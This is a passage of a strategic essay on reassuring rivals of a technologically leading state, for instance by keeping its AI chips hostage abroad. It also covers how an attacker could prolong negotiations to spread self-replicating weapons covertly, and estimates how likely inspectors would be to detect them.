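Patell and Guest consider how a leader could reassure such rivals. The leader may not keep today's promises once it is much stronger, and the people in charge may change or become more aggressive. One of their more speculative proposals is for the leader to keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, which could destroy them if the leader attacked. They think complete reassurance would be very hard to give but may not be necessary. Rivals who doubt that the leader will become dominant, or that it would abuse its position, may need only a little more confidence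 to decide against war.

### An attack prepared during the talks

An agent that plans to attack has a reason to prolong negotiations, because it could use the time to spread replicators quietly. If the talks lasted more than about a month, the time replicators need to travel would offer no protection. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, similarly pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation while hiding how strongly he supported Austria's plans against Serbia.

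Detection before the open attack would then decide the outcome. Suppose the talks last 180 days and the attacker starts with one replicator whose τ is 30 days. By the end there would be about 400 replicators. If monitors inspected every possible hiding place once a year and recognised every replicator they met, they could expect to make about 33 discoveries during the talks. Replicators that stopped copying themselves could still be found. If 1,000 dormant ones were spread at random, the monitors would find about half of them in the same period.

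These figures fall to zero if the monitors don't recognise the replicators' design or can't enter the place where the attacker keeps them. Gubrud proposed that countries let one another monitor their territory to confirm that nobody was building weapons on a massive scale. This could reveal a large stockpile, but not a few replicators in a sealed laboratory.

Discovery of the replicators could also start the war that the talks were meant to prevent. The victim would learn that an attack was coming, and an agent that expects an attack often does better to strike first. A victim with a working shield could destroy the replicators and continue negotiating, but one without a shield might have only hours to choose between striking and waiting.
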